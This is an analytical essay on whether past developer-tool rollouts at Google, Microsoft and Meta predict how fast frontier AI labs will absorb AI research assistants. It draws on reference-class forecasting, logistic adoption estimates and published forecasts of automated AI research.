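# Whether past developer-tool rollouts are a valid reference class for AI research assistants

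## The question and how reference classes work

A developer-tool rollout introduces a new programming tool, such as a code-review or build system, to a company's engineers. At large technology companies, these rollouts have often taken years. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), are now introducing AI research assistants, which do part of the work of building and studying AI models. Forecasters disagree about whether the older rollouts are a good guide to how quickly these assistants will change the labs' work. The answer affects estimates of how fast AI itself will improve.

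In a hypothetical case, a lab finishes training a coding agent (an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with little human input) that is clearly better than the last one. Two forecasters estimate how soon the lab's research will change. One collects ten earlier tool rollouts at big software companies and finds that the typical tool took three years to go from being used by 10% of engineers to 90% (its 10–90 time). She forecasts three years. Her colleague forecasts six months because the lab built the agent itself, the agent can read the code it will be working on, and two rivals have agents of their own.

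Her ten rollouts are a reference class, a set of past cases used to forecast a new one. His objections are disanalogies, which are differences between the past cases and the new one that could change the forecast. Many differences, such as the agent's nicer name, couldn't change it, and much of the argument is about telling the two kinds apart. She has also switched subjects, since her data are about engineers starting to use a tool and her forecast is about research.

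### What AI research consists of, and what the agents do in it

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI R&D into four stages. Researchers generate and rank ideas, design experiments (which includes writing and debugging code and assembling data), run the experiments, and analyse the results. Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run can involve watching many machines for signs of failure and fixing problems as they arise.

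*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the same work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the experiment code, look for bugs, make things run faster and build the simulated environments in which models train. The jobs overlap, but the division is useful here because coding agents were first used for engineering work.

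*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, is named after the US database of occupations and their tasks. It lists over sixty tasks in AI research and development and rates each from 0 to 5 for how much of it current AI automates. At 3, the AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

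Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the results along with figures from OpenAI. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator on more than 90%. None of the work Anthropic measured reached level 5. Claude also writes over 90% of the code that enters the company's codebase. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour.

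Agents now write most of the code, but Pistillo and colleagues find that staff still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found the same split among users at large. In about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

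The split is moving, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Choosing one step at a time is a form of judgement, but a narrower one than deciding what a lab should work on next year.

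### The inside view and the outside view

The first forecaster's method goes back to the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they distinguished what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what she knows about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the first kind of information includes the author, style and plot, and the second is how novels sell. They argued that people rely on the first kind even when it is scanty and unreliable.

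This is one reason plans run late. A building opens on schedule only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people tend to miss this when they estimate by thinking through the plan. If they ask how long such buildings usually take, their estimate already allows for mishaps, and they don't have to guess which ones will happen. Kahneman and Tversky later called these two approaches the inside view and the outside view.

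Kahneman's favourite illustration, which he recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*, comes from a team he led in the 1970s to write a textbook on decision making for Israeli high schools. The members' estimates of the time to a finished draft clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had just given an optimistic estimate like everyone else's, how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, and it took eight more years to finish the book.

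Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside view a fluke. He defends the method on general grounds, provided the forecaster chooses the reference class properly. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes him calling the choice for the textbook "pretty obvious", since the team was making a new curriculum and other teams had made new curricula.

The outside view doesn't require anyone to throw away what they know about the case. Kahneman and Tversky gave a rule for combining the two:

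*corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)*

Here ρ is the correlation between forecasts of this kind and actual outcomes. In their example, books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, and an editor predicts 12,000 for one manuscript based on his impression of it. He thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough estimate of ρ, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

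For the invented lab, the class average is 36 months and the colleague's estimate is 6. If details like his predict adoption times with a correlation of 0.6, the method gives 18 months; if the correlation is 0.2, it gives 30. The two forecasters may agree on every fact about the lab and still make very different forecasts, because they disagree about how well such facts have predicted adoption times in the past. AI labs have hardly any track record from which to estimate this.

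A forecaster who follows this rule will almost never predict something unprecedented, as the colleague could object and Kahneman and Tversky conceded. They answered that a forecaster who tries to catch the few exceptional cases will also label many ordinary ones exceptional, and that in most situations this does more harm than good. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, add that decision makers strongly tend to treat their problems as unique. People inside a frontier lab are about as exposed to that tendency as anyone could be, though they might be right that their problem is unique.

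### Choosing the class

So far the reference class has been taken as given, but a single case belongs to many classes. The probability of an event can change with the class the forecaster chooses, and the event itself doesn't determine which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The publisher in Kahneman and Tversky's example faces a practical version of it, because the novel could be compared with the author's other books, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The widest class has the most data but mixes very different books. The author's own books are the closest comparison, but there are few of them and the new one may fall outside their range.

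A new coding agent is harder to assign to a reference class than a novel, because it fits more than one. It is a developer tool at a software company, and some of the observers Toner and colleagues describe would compare it to modern programming languages replacing machine code, or to spreadsheets replacing paper. It is also the latest in a line of models that the lab has given its own staff, often before releasing them to the public. That class points to a much shorter wait.

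The probability based on developer tools and the one based on in-house models can both be true if each is stated as conditional on its class, but the lab still has to choose one to plan on. Treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't remove that choice, because the forecaster then needs to know which class her beliefs should follow.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. The tools are therefore more useful to an insurer with a million policies than to someone forecasting one transition at a handful of labs. *The outside view* describes a 2012 study by Lovallo and colleagues of private equity investment decisions, which found that an outside view did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker.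 Two or three well-remembered rollouts are analogies of this kind, and are too few to serve as a reference class.

A reference class is informative about an outcome to the extent that the causes that determined that outcome in past cases also operate in the new one. The same class can therefore be useful for predicting one outcome but not another. Suppose the novelist has written four books and a film of the fifth is already in production. Her earlier books are a good class for predicting when she will deliver the manuscript, because her working habits determined the date then and will again now. They are a poor class for predicting sales, because none of them had a film.

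Whether a delay in adopting an old tool applies to a new one depends on its cause. If engineers were slow to adopt an old build system because they had to learn its commands, and the new agent takes instructions in plain English, the old delay is weak evidence about the new one. If the delay came from a security team that had to approve every change to the release process, and the lab has such a team, the delay carries over. Readers can't tell which case applies if they are given only an average delay of three years.

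The test relies on reasoning about causes, as the inside view does, so a clever person could use it to dismiss any precedent by finding a disanalogy. A disanalogy therefore needs some evidence that the difference changes the speed of adoption. Past cases can sometimes show whether it does. For example, if tools that companies built for themselves spread no faster than tools they bought, a lab having built its own assistant is a weaker reason to expect fast adoption.

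### Uptake, absorption and faster progress

Kahneman and Tversky noticed that which reference class fits can depend on the quantity being predicted. For example, development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but easier to compare by percentage overrun. The question "How soon will research change?" combines three quantities, so we also need to specify which one we are predicting before choosing a class.

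Uptake means that staff start using a tool and keep using it, which a company can measure by counting users. Absorption means that an organisation changes its work so that using the tool yields more or better results. This is harder to see, and companies often fall back on a rough measure of output, the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes accepted into the shared codebase). Faster AI progress means that models improve faster than they otherwise would have. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish the extent of automation from its effects, and they warn that difficulties in fitting AI into real work could reduce the speed-up.

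A lab can have one of these without the next. Every engineer may use the new agent within a month while the queue for human review doubles and nothing ships sooner. Or the lab may reorganise its reviews and merge four times as much code, but its experiments may still have to wait for the same chips. Nobody knows how much a gain in productivity speeds up AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claims about one of its models, guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which Redwood Research reads as about fortyfold and finds hard to believe. Because these estimates differ so much, even a good forecast of uptake leaves the pace of progress very uncertain.

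Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to research assistants. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration beginning in April 2024. The acceleration began well before agents wrote most of the labs' code, and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

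The most direct attempt to isolate AI's contribution is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks on internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, surveys and about fifteen interviews. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning in full.

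Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, a doubling of the pace plausibly due to AI. If the central estimate is about right, forecasts that research won't speed up at all for years are already wrong for at least one lab. The estimate doesn't show how much faster research could get with the same agents once the lab has reorganised around them.

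That leaves three positions. The first is that the precedent applies, so labs will be slow both to take up AI research assistants and to get more research out of them, as big companies were with earlier tools. The second is that it doesn't apply, because the causes of the old delays are absent or much weaker in a frontier lab. The middle position is that it applies to absorption but not uptake, so staff will start using the agents almost at once, but the lab will take far longer to rearrange its work around them.

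## The case that earlier rollouts predict slow absorption

The case that frontier labs will be slow to absorb new tools depends on dated examples of big software companies doing so slowly. Google, Meta and Microsoft have each published accounts of how their engineers adopted new tools. Companies have little reason to write about tools they abandoned, so these accounts probably make rollouts look quicker and more successful than they usually are.

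### Five rollouts

Two of the tools look for faults in code at Google. Static analysis finds likely bugs without running the program, and *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes the company's efforts to get engineers to use it between 2006 and 2018. Code coverage measures how much of a program its tests run. *Code Coverage at Google* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2019) reports several years of data on how many projects used an automated version.

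Microsoft moved the Windows code to Git, a widely used open-source system for tracking code changes. The company described the preparations in *Scaling Git (and some back story)* (2017) and the move in *The largest Git repo on the planet* (2017).

The other two tools write code with AI. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2023) describes CodeCompose, which suggests how to finish a line as a Meta engineer types it. Transform Code, a Google tool, makes a small edit to existing code when an engineer types an instruction such as "add tests". *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) measures its effect on the people who adopted it.

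| Tool | Who built it | Mandatory? | From launch to majority use | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis, Google (from 2006) | Outside academics at first, then Google | No, though some checks block faulty code | Up to 12 years, with three failed attempts | Engineers applied about 3,000 automated fixes a day by 2018 |
| Automated code coverage, Google (from 2012) | Google, on top of existing libraries | No, but projects could require it | 3 to 7 years | None; 45% of surveyed engineers often used it when writing changes |
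| Move of Windows to Git, Microsoft (2017) | Open-source developers; Microsoft added the layer that made it scale | Yes | One weekend, after a pilot with a few hundred engineers | None; output held steady |
| CodeCompose, Meta (2023) | Meta | No, but on by default | 4 weeks to switch it on for everyone | It wrote 8% of code; no productivity figure |
| Transform Code, Google (2024) | Google | No | About a year | 17.5% more changes submitted |

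The coverage data come closest to a published figure for how long adoption took to rise from 10% to 90%. Fewer than 20% of Google's projects used the automated coverage system before 2015. By early 2019 more than 84% seem to have used it, based on a remark that the share of projects not using it was smaller than the 16% of survey comments that were negative. In the Transform Code study, about 36,000 engineers began using the tool during 2024 and 18,000 didn't.

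The five tools' times range from a weekend to as much as twelve years. If a forecaster treats these tools and her new case as random draws from one population, the chance that the new case falls between the fastest and the slowest is (5 − 1)/(5 + 1), or two in three. Even a forecast as vague as "between a weekend and twelve years" would then be wrong a third of the time, so this class can't support a confident estimate of three years.

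Much of the difference in adoption speed came from whether projects or engineers had to opt in. Microsoft moved about 2,000 Windows engineers from the old system to Git over a weekend. Meta turned CodeCompose on by default in its code editors, and fewer than 1% of engineers turned it off. At Google, each project had to turn on coverage, and each engineer had to choose to use Transform Code. A lab can turn on an agent for all its staff as easily as Meta did, so this history gives little reason to expect slow uptake.

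Earlier rollouts give more reason to expect slow absorption, partly because the ones that look quick are timed from after the preparation was done. Microsoft had decided to overhaul its engineering tools a couple of years before the Windows team switched over a weekend. Meta spent about a year building CodeCompose. Google's oldest recorded plans for automated coverage date from 2006, six years before the version whose adoption Ivanković and colleagues tracked.

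Making a tool available also doesn't mean that people get much out of it. Murali and colleagues reported that 16,000 Meta engineers had seen at least one suggestion from CodeCompose, and that they accepted 22% of the suggestions they saw. That is a successful launch, but not one that would transform how Meta writes software.

Google's rollout of AI code completion, a similar tool, lasted longer. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) reported that in July 2022 more than 10,000 engineers were using the tool and it supplied about 3% of new code. Engineers who had it took 6% less time between one build or test and the next than a control group. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that by June 2024 the tool was completing half of all characters, excluding pasted text. In March 2025 the share was about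 71% on that measure, or 29% with most pasted text counted.

Thousands of people had the tool for a good while before it wrote much of their code. But Chandra and Tabachnyk attribute the increase to larger models and a better interface, so some of the delay was a wait for a better tool, which a lab that starts with a strong agent avoids.

The evidence on productivity is also mixed. Tabachnyk and colleagues say that AI features have their effect some time after launch, once the features have matured and people are used to them. But in their own data on Transform Code, the gains were largest in the first two months after an engineer adopted it and smaller later. If people needed a long time to learn to use the tool well, the gains should have grown. Novelty may explain some of the early jump.

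The 17.5% figure comes from comparing the change in adopters' output with the change among non-adopters over the same months, adjusting for factors such as role and seniority. It could still be too high if people tend to adopt the tool just as they start a busy period of coding. *How much does AI impact development speed*, a randomised trial of Google's AI tools in 2024, found that they cut time on one realistic task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Gains of this size are useful but far smaller than a lab would need to double its pace of research.

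### Where the time went

An engineer first has to notice a tool, learn it and remember to use it. Chandra and Tabachnyk found that features which users had to remember to trigger failed to scale. This problem can be easy to fix. When Google added a small button beside selected code, the number of engineers who tried Transform Code rose by 64% in an experiment lasting about a month. Some Windows engineers also found Git frustrating to learn, although their main complaint was that it was slow. According to InfoQ (2017), over 70% of those surveyed were still at least somewhat satisfied. The effort of learning a tool looks like the weakest part of the case for slow absorption.

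Earning engineers' trust took longer. FindBugs, the first static-analysis tool that Google tried, found plenty of real bugs. In May 2009, the company set aside a week for hundreds of engineers to work through its warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and fixed 640. Many of the rest were correct but too minor to be worth fixing, and engineers lost confidence in a tool that kept raising them.

Google's tool builders came to count any warning that an engineer ignored as an "effective false positive", even if the warning was correct. One check they introduced in 2014 was always correct, but someone reported it as broken about once a week until the team reworded its message. The team switched off any set of checks if more than about 10% of the responses to it were complaints, and kept it off until its author had improved it.

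AI suggestions ran into the same problem when they looked right but didn't compile. Tabachnyk and Nikolov describe a filter that caught 80% of such suggestions. Over six weeks, engineers' acceptance rate rose by a factor of 1.9 in languages with the filter and 1.3 in languages without it. Tabachnyk and Nikolov presume that trust explains the difference. If they are right, people can learn to trust a tool within weeks once it stops wasting their time, and distrust lasts for years mainly when the tool stays bad.

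Old systems caused some of the longest delays. Measuring coverage makes programs larger and slower, so tests that used to pass ran out of time or memory. A project that couldn't use Google's system usually had only a few such failures, but the causes differed between projects, so the team had to make hundreds of individual fixes.

Microsoft's obstacle was the size of its code. Git normally copies a project's whole history to every engineer's machine, and the Windows project held 3.5 million files and took up about 300 gigabytes. Microsoft considered breaking the code into smaller pieces, but the code had become too tangled after twenty years of growth. The company lost six months trying to join many small repositories together. It then spent close to a year building a layer that fetches files only when someone needs them. Without that layer, many commands would have taken from half an hour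 to several hours, and a few would never have finished.

Approval and compliance requirements also slow rollouts. Any Google engineer can propose a change to any code, but an owner of that code has to approve it. Before the static-analysis team could make a new check block faulty code, it had to fix every existing instance across the company and send the fixes, in small changes, to the right teams for review. Microsoft's plan to keep its code in the cloud raised questions about security and compliance, and winning over enough people took time. AI adds to the reviewing. Chandra and Tabachnyk observe that an engineer who accepts its suggestions spends more of the day checking code and less writing it.

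Finally, people have to agree to change how they work together. Microsoft's divisions were loyal to their own tools, and the company chose Git without reaching a consensus. Microsoft reported in May 2017 that about 3,500 of the roughly 4,000 Windows engineers had moved to Git. The remaining teams were looking for a gap between deadlines.

These obstacles often come in sequence, so removing one may not help much. Early in 2015 Google advertised code coverage in an internal bulletin called *Testing on the Toilet*, and the number of projects using it rose sharply. Then growth slowed. The advertisement had made teams aware of the tool, but many interested teams couldn't integrate it because the system couldn't yet handle their code. Ivanković and colleagues suspect that the steep climb would have continued with better infrastructure.

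The same could happen with an agent. Plain-English instructions leave users little to learn, and people quickly come to trust a good enough model. But the lab still has old code, people who must approve changes, security rules, and teams with deadlines. An advocate of the precedent only has to show that one of the old causes of delay survives and is still slow.

Google's use of static analysis is also the clearest case in the class of engineers being slow to adopt a tool that already worked. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs in 2006. Google ran it every night and put the results on a dashboard, but engineers seldom visited the dashboard because it was outside their usual work. A small team then filed bug reports by hand but couldn't sustain the effort. Google next posted the warnings as comments during code review, but dropped them in 2011 when it replaced the review system.

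Google eventually succeeded by rearranging the work. It ran some checks during compilation, so that a serious fault stopped the engineer immediately, and the rest during a redesigned code review. Engineers judged 74% of the problems flagged during compilation to be real, against 21% of those flagged after the code had gone in, partly because other checks had usually caught the worst errors by then. By January 2018 most of Google's engineers used these tools daily, and few used FindBugs. Most of the new checks were simple, but the company had needed up to twelve years to find out where to put them.

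### Electric factories and the four stages

Economists tell a bigger version of this story about electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machinery through gears and belts. At first, owners switched to electric power but left the rest of the factory alone, and they gained little. The benefits came after they realised that electricity could power a machine wherever it stood, which let them lay out the factory around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and fired people, and the whole process took about 40 years.

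That account comes from a machine-learning conference keynote by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, meaning that it may matter as much as electricity did, but its effects will arrive through the same slow process.

They divide the process into four stages and often illustrate it with software. In the first, methods improve, as when a developer trains a better language model. In the second, companies turn the methods into products such as coding agents. In the third, early adoption, individuals try the products and work out how to use them. Programmers, for example, began with "vibe coding", which proved a poor way to write software that a business depends on, and have since developed more careful habits. In the fourth, adaptation,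 organisations, and sometimes whole industries and their laws, change to make use of what the products can do.

Adaptation is the slowest stage. Narayanan says that it takes decades and "has not really started yet", even in software engineering. In their guide to the argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why adaptation should be slower than early adoption. A person can learn a new tool alone, but changing an institution requires many people to coordinate, and sometimes they fail to. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks.

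The guide also warns against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, and most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' summary and critique of the argument, repeats a similar finding from the original essay that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures describe the general public at an early date, not staff at a frontier lab, where agents already write most of the code.

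Narayanan gives a further reason for caution, which would apply inside a lab: an agent's test score doesn't show how reliable it is. An agent that scores 70% might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. A manager can hand over work to the first kind of agent but has to check everything from the second. His team found that over roughly two years, models from three frontier companies became much more accurate, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. FindBugs had a related problem, because people had to sort its useful output from the rest, and the sorting cancelled out the benefit.

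The 40-year delay may be a poor guide to how quickly a handful of labs could change the way they do research. It is the time an industry took, and the fastest factory presumably took much less. Some of the delay must have come from owners waiting for buildings and engines to wear out, whereas a lab can change its procedure for reviewing experiments without that wait. A lab also doesn't need new labour laws before it can reorganise a research team.

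It's also unclear what would count as the start of adaptation. Narayanan admits he can only speculate about what it will look like, but he guesses that software may become so cheap that each team makes its own, and that we may no longer need software companies. If that is the standard, adaptation has barely begun. But a lab could get several times as much research done long before software companies disappear. METR's tentative finding that AI assistance explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is compatible with Narayanan's claim if early adoption alone can produce gains of that size. In that case, slow adaptation limits how large the gains eventually become, but it is weak evidence about whether research will speed up soon.

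### An extension of the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from technologies that spread through whole economies, chiefly electricity, rather than from developer tools, and their conclusion is about society. Second Thoughts describes the argument in the same general terms and adds that the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone all fitted the pattern of slow absorption despite grand claims at the time. The inference from Google's and Microsoft's old tools to AI labs mainly extends this reasoning from an economy to a single company, and it shouldn't be attributed to Narayanan and Kapoor.

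The extension has some merit, since a lab is much more like Google's engineering department than a nineteenth-century factory, and the causes of delay at Google are documented in some detail. But it loses much of what makes the original argument persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slow because AI has to get past regulators, obtain the unwritten knowledge of doctors and lawyers, and wait for clinical trials that can last 10 to 15 years. Most of those obstacles lie outside the lab. An AI system that proposes a change to how a model is trained needs computing power and someone's approval, but not a clinical trial.

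Narayanan concedes that programmers took up coding agents particularly rapidly, so he isn't predicting slow uptake. He thinks the gain is limited because writing code was perhaps a third of the job. He also offers his framework as a guide only "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors to themselves.

He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't expect it to change everything. AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, so he accepts that self-improvement could greatly increase models' speed and efficiency in the near term, but he doubts it would soon supply the creativity of human researchers. In a footnote to their guide, he and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

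AI research assistants are the most direct route to recursive self-improvement, the area where Narayanan and Kapoor trust their framework least. The framework is therefore weaker evidence that labs will be slow to benefit from these assistants than the rollouts themselves, particularly the years that Google and Microsoft spent fitting good tools into old code and established ways of working.

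## The case that AI research assistants belong to a different class

People who think the precedent fails can point to Anthropic, where coding agents already write most of the code. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its agent, Claude Code, its models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code it merged. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, citing the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale.

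That took nineteen months. Nineteen months after Google launched its automated coverage system, fewer than a fifth of the company's projects used it.

### A 10–90 time for Claude's share of the code

Three figures aren't enough to read off a 10–90 time directly, so we have to assume a shape for the curve that joins them. Studies of adoption often use the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. It starts slowly, climbs fastest at the halfway mark and levels off towards 100%:

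*share = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))*

Here t is the time in months, m is the month in which the share reaches half, and r is the growth rate. The arithmetic is easier with odds, which are the share divided by one minus the share. On a logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor every month, and r is the natural logarithm of that factor.

Suppose Claude wrote 3% of the code in February 2025 and 80% fifteen months later. The odds rose from 3/97, or about 0.031, to 80/20, or 4. That is a factor of about 129, whose natural logarithm is 4.86, so the log-odds grew by about 0.32 a month. Going from 10% to 90% raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, whose logarithm is 4.39. At the same growth rate, this takes about 13.6 months.

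The 3% starting share is a guess, but changing it has little effect on how long Claude's share took to rise from 10% to 90%. That time is about 12.5 months if Claude started at 2% and about 15 months if it started at 5%. On the 3% curve, Claude's share passed 10% in June 2025, reached 50% around the start of 2026 and passed 90% in summer 2026.

Any two points fix a logistic curve exactly, so only the September figure tests this one. The curve implies about 94% for that month, which fits "more than 90%". But the test is weak because the two figures may not count the same thing. The May figure covers lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, since the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders had already claimed 90% or more using a looser count that included scripts and experimental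 code.

Montoro points out that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. If the September figure uses a looser count, the share may have barely moved since May, but the rise to 80% holds either way.

### How it compares with the older tools

The same formula gives 10–90 times for two of Google's tools, using the figures that Google's engineers published.

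| Tool | What the figures count | Start | End | Implied 10–90 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Anthropic | Merged lines of code | 3%, February 2025 | 80%, May 2026 | 13.6 months |
| AI code completion, Google | Characters of new code | 3%, July 2022 | 50%, June 2024 | 29 months |
| Automated coverage, Google | Projects | About 20%, start of 2015 | About 84%, early 2019 | 69 months |

Claude spread about five times as fast as the coverage system, but only about twice as fast as code completion. Code completion is the closer comparison because it is the more recent AI tool and both series count code, although the later Google figure leaves out pasted text. Part of the gap between Claude and the older tools may therefore come from something AI coding tools share, rather than from anything specific to frontier labs.

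As with code completion, part of the time was spent waiting for better models. Anthropic released several generations of Claude between February 2025 and May 2026, and staff may have adopted each one in much less than 13.6 months.

Comparing Claude with the coverage system is riskier, because a share of code differs from a share of people or projects. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a circulating post that confused the two. If a fifth of the engineers let an agent write all their code and each merged sixteen times as much as each of their colleagues, the agent would write 80% of the code while 80% of the engineers didn't use it. Google had the opposite pattern in 2022, when thousands of engineers had code completion but it wrote very little of their code.

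Claude's share of the code can rise without anyone typing less. Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, so the fifth that Claude didn't write could be 1.6 times the engineer's entire earlier output. Some engineers have stopped typing, including one who told colleagues they hadn't written any code themselves in about five months, but we can't work out how many from the share alone.

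The company also reported these figures about itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed outside evaluators who would monitor such figures. For now, the closest external review is METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, which found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other labs seem to be moving in the same direction, given how much agent labour OpenAI's researchers use, but nobody has published a comparable series for them.

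Even with these reservations, the record makes it hard to forecast slow uptake at frontier labs. It provides much less evidence about absorption. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into production, yet the company didn't believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

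### Forecasts that rest on this view

In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark estimates a 60% or greater chance that AI research without human involvement will be possible by the end of 2028, meaning that a frontier model could train its own successor. He puts the chance at 30% for 2027. Clark co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, but he bases this forecast mainly on public information.

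His argument begins with engineering, where he thinks AI can already do vast amounts of the work and perhaps all of it. One of his examples is CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can get a published paper's code running and reproduce the results. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In another example, Anthropic asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The average speed-up went from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

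Clark then argues that research is less different from engineering than it sounds. Big ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, are rare. In between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. AI could keep that cycle going without being very original, though more slowly than if it had good ideas of its own. Clark kept his figure for 2027 down because he thought progress still needed some unorthodox ideas, and AI had not yet supplied them in a major way. If research has not been automated by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix.

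Nearly all of this evidence concerns what models can do, so someone who accepts the developer-tool precedent could agree with every score and still expect labs to take years to reorganise around the models. That objection mostly doesn't apply to Clark's forecast as he defines it, because a model that *could* train its successor would count even if no lab let it.

A lab might well not let it. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes a passage from the amended prospectus in which Anthropic says it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. Turning Clark's 60% into a forecast of how labs will actually work in 2028 requires an added premise about adoption, and the old rollouts are relevant again to that premise.

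In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, AI policy writer Dean Ball expects each lab's effective workforce to grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents. He asks readers to accept that AI research is largely made up of tasks like optimising software and testing experiments, that much of this is software engineering, that models are now highly competent at it, and that lab staff are truthful about how much code AI writes.

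The early part of Ball's forecast has held up well. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic in August. An agent isn't equivalent to an employee, so this result is weaker than it looks, but the scale matches Ball's prediction.

He is far less certain about what such a workforce would achieve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a lab's researchers find enough efficiency improvements each year to get about four times as much from the same computing power. Ball writes this as 400% a year and considers what would happen with ten times as many researchers:

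- If the gains grew in proportion, the figure would be 4,000%, which he thinks unlikely.
- If human researchers were already finding most of the practical improvements, it might be 800%, or only 480%.
- In the worst case, the agents would find the same improvements that people would have found, only sooner.

Labs would also still have to decide which experiments get computing power. Ball expects that to remain a matter of office politics, which is harder to automate than coding. He therefore forecasts fast uptake but leaves the gains an open question, and someone who expects slow absorption could accept much of his essay.

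OpenAI has published its own targets. It aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and is aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Ball describes the plan as hundreds of thousands of interns, followed by a fully automated workforce. A company has reasons to announce ambitious targets, such as attracting investors and recruits.

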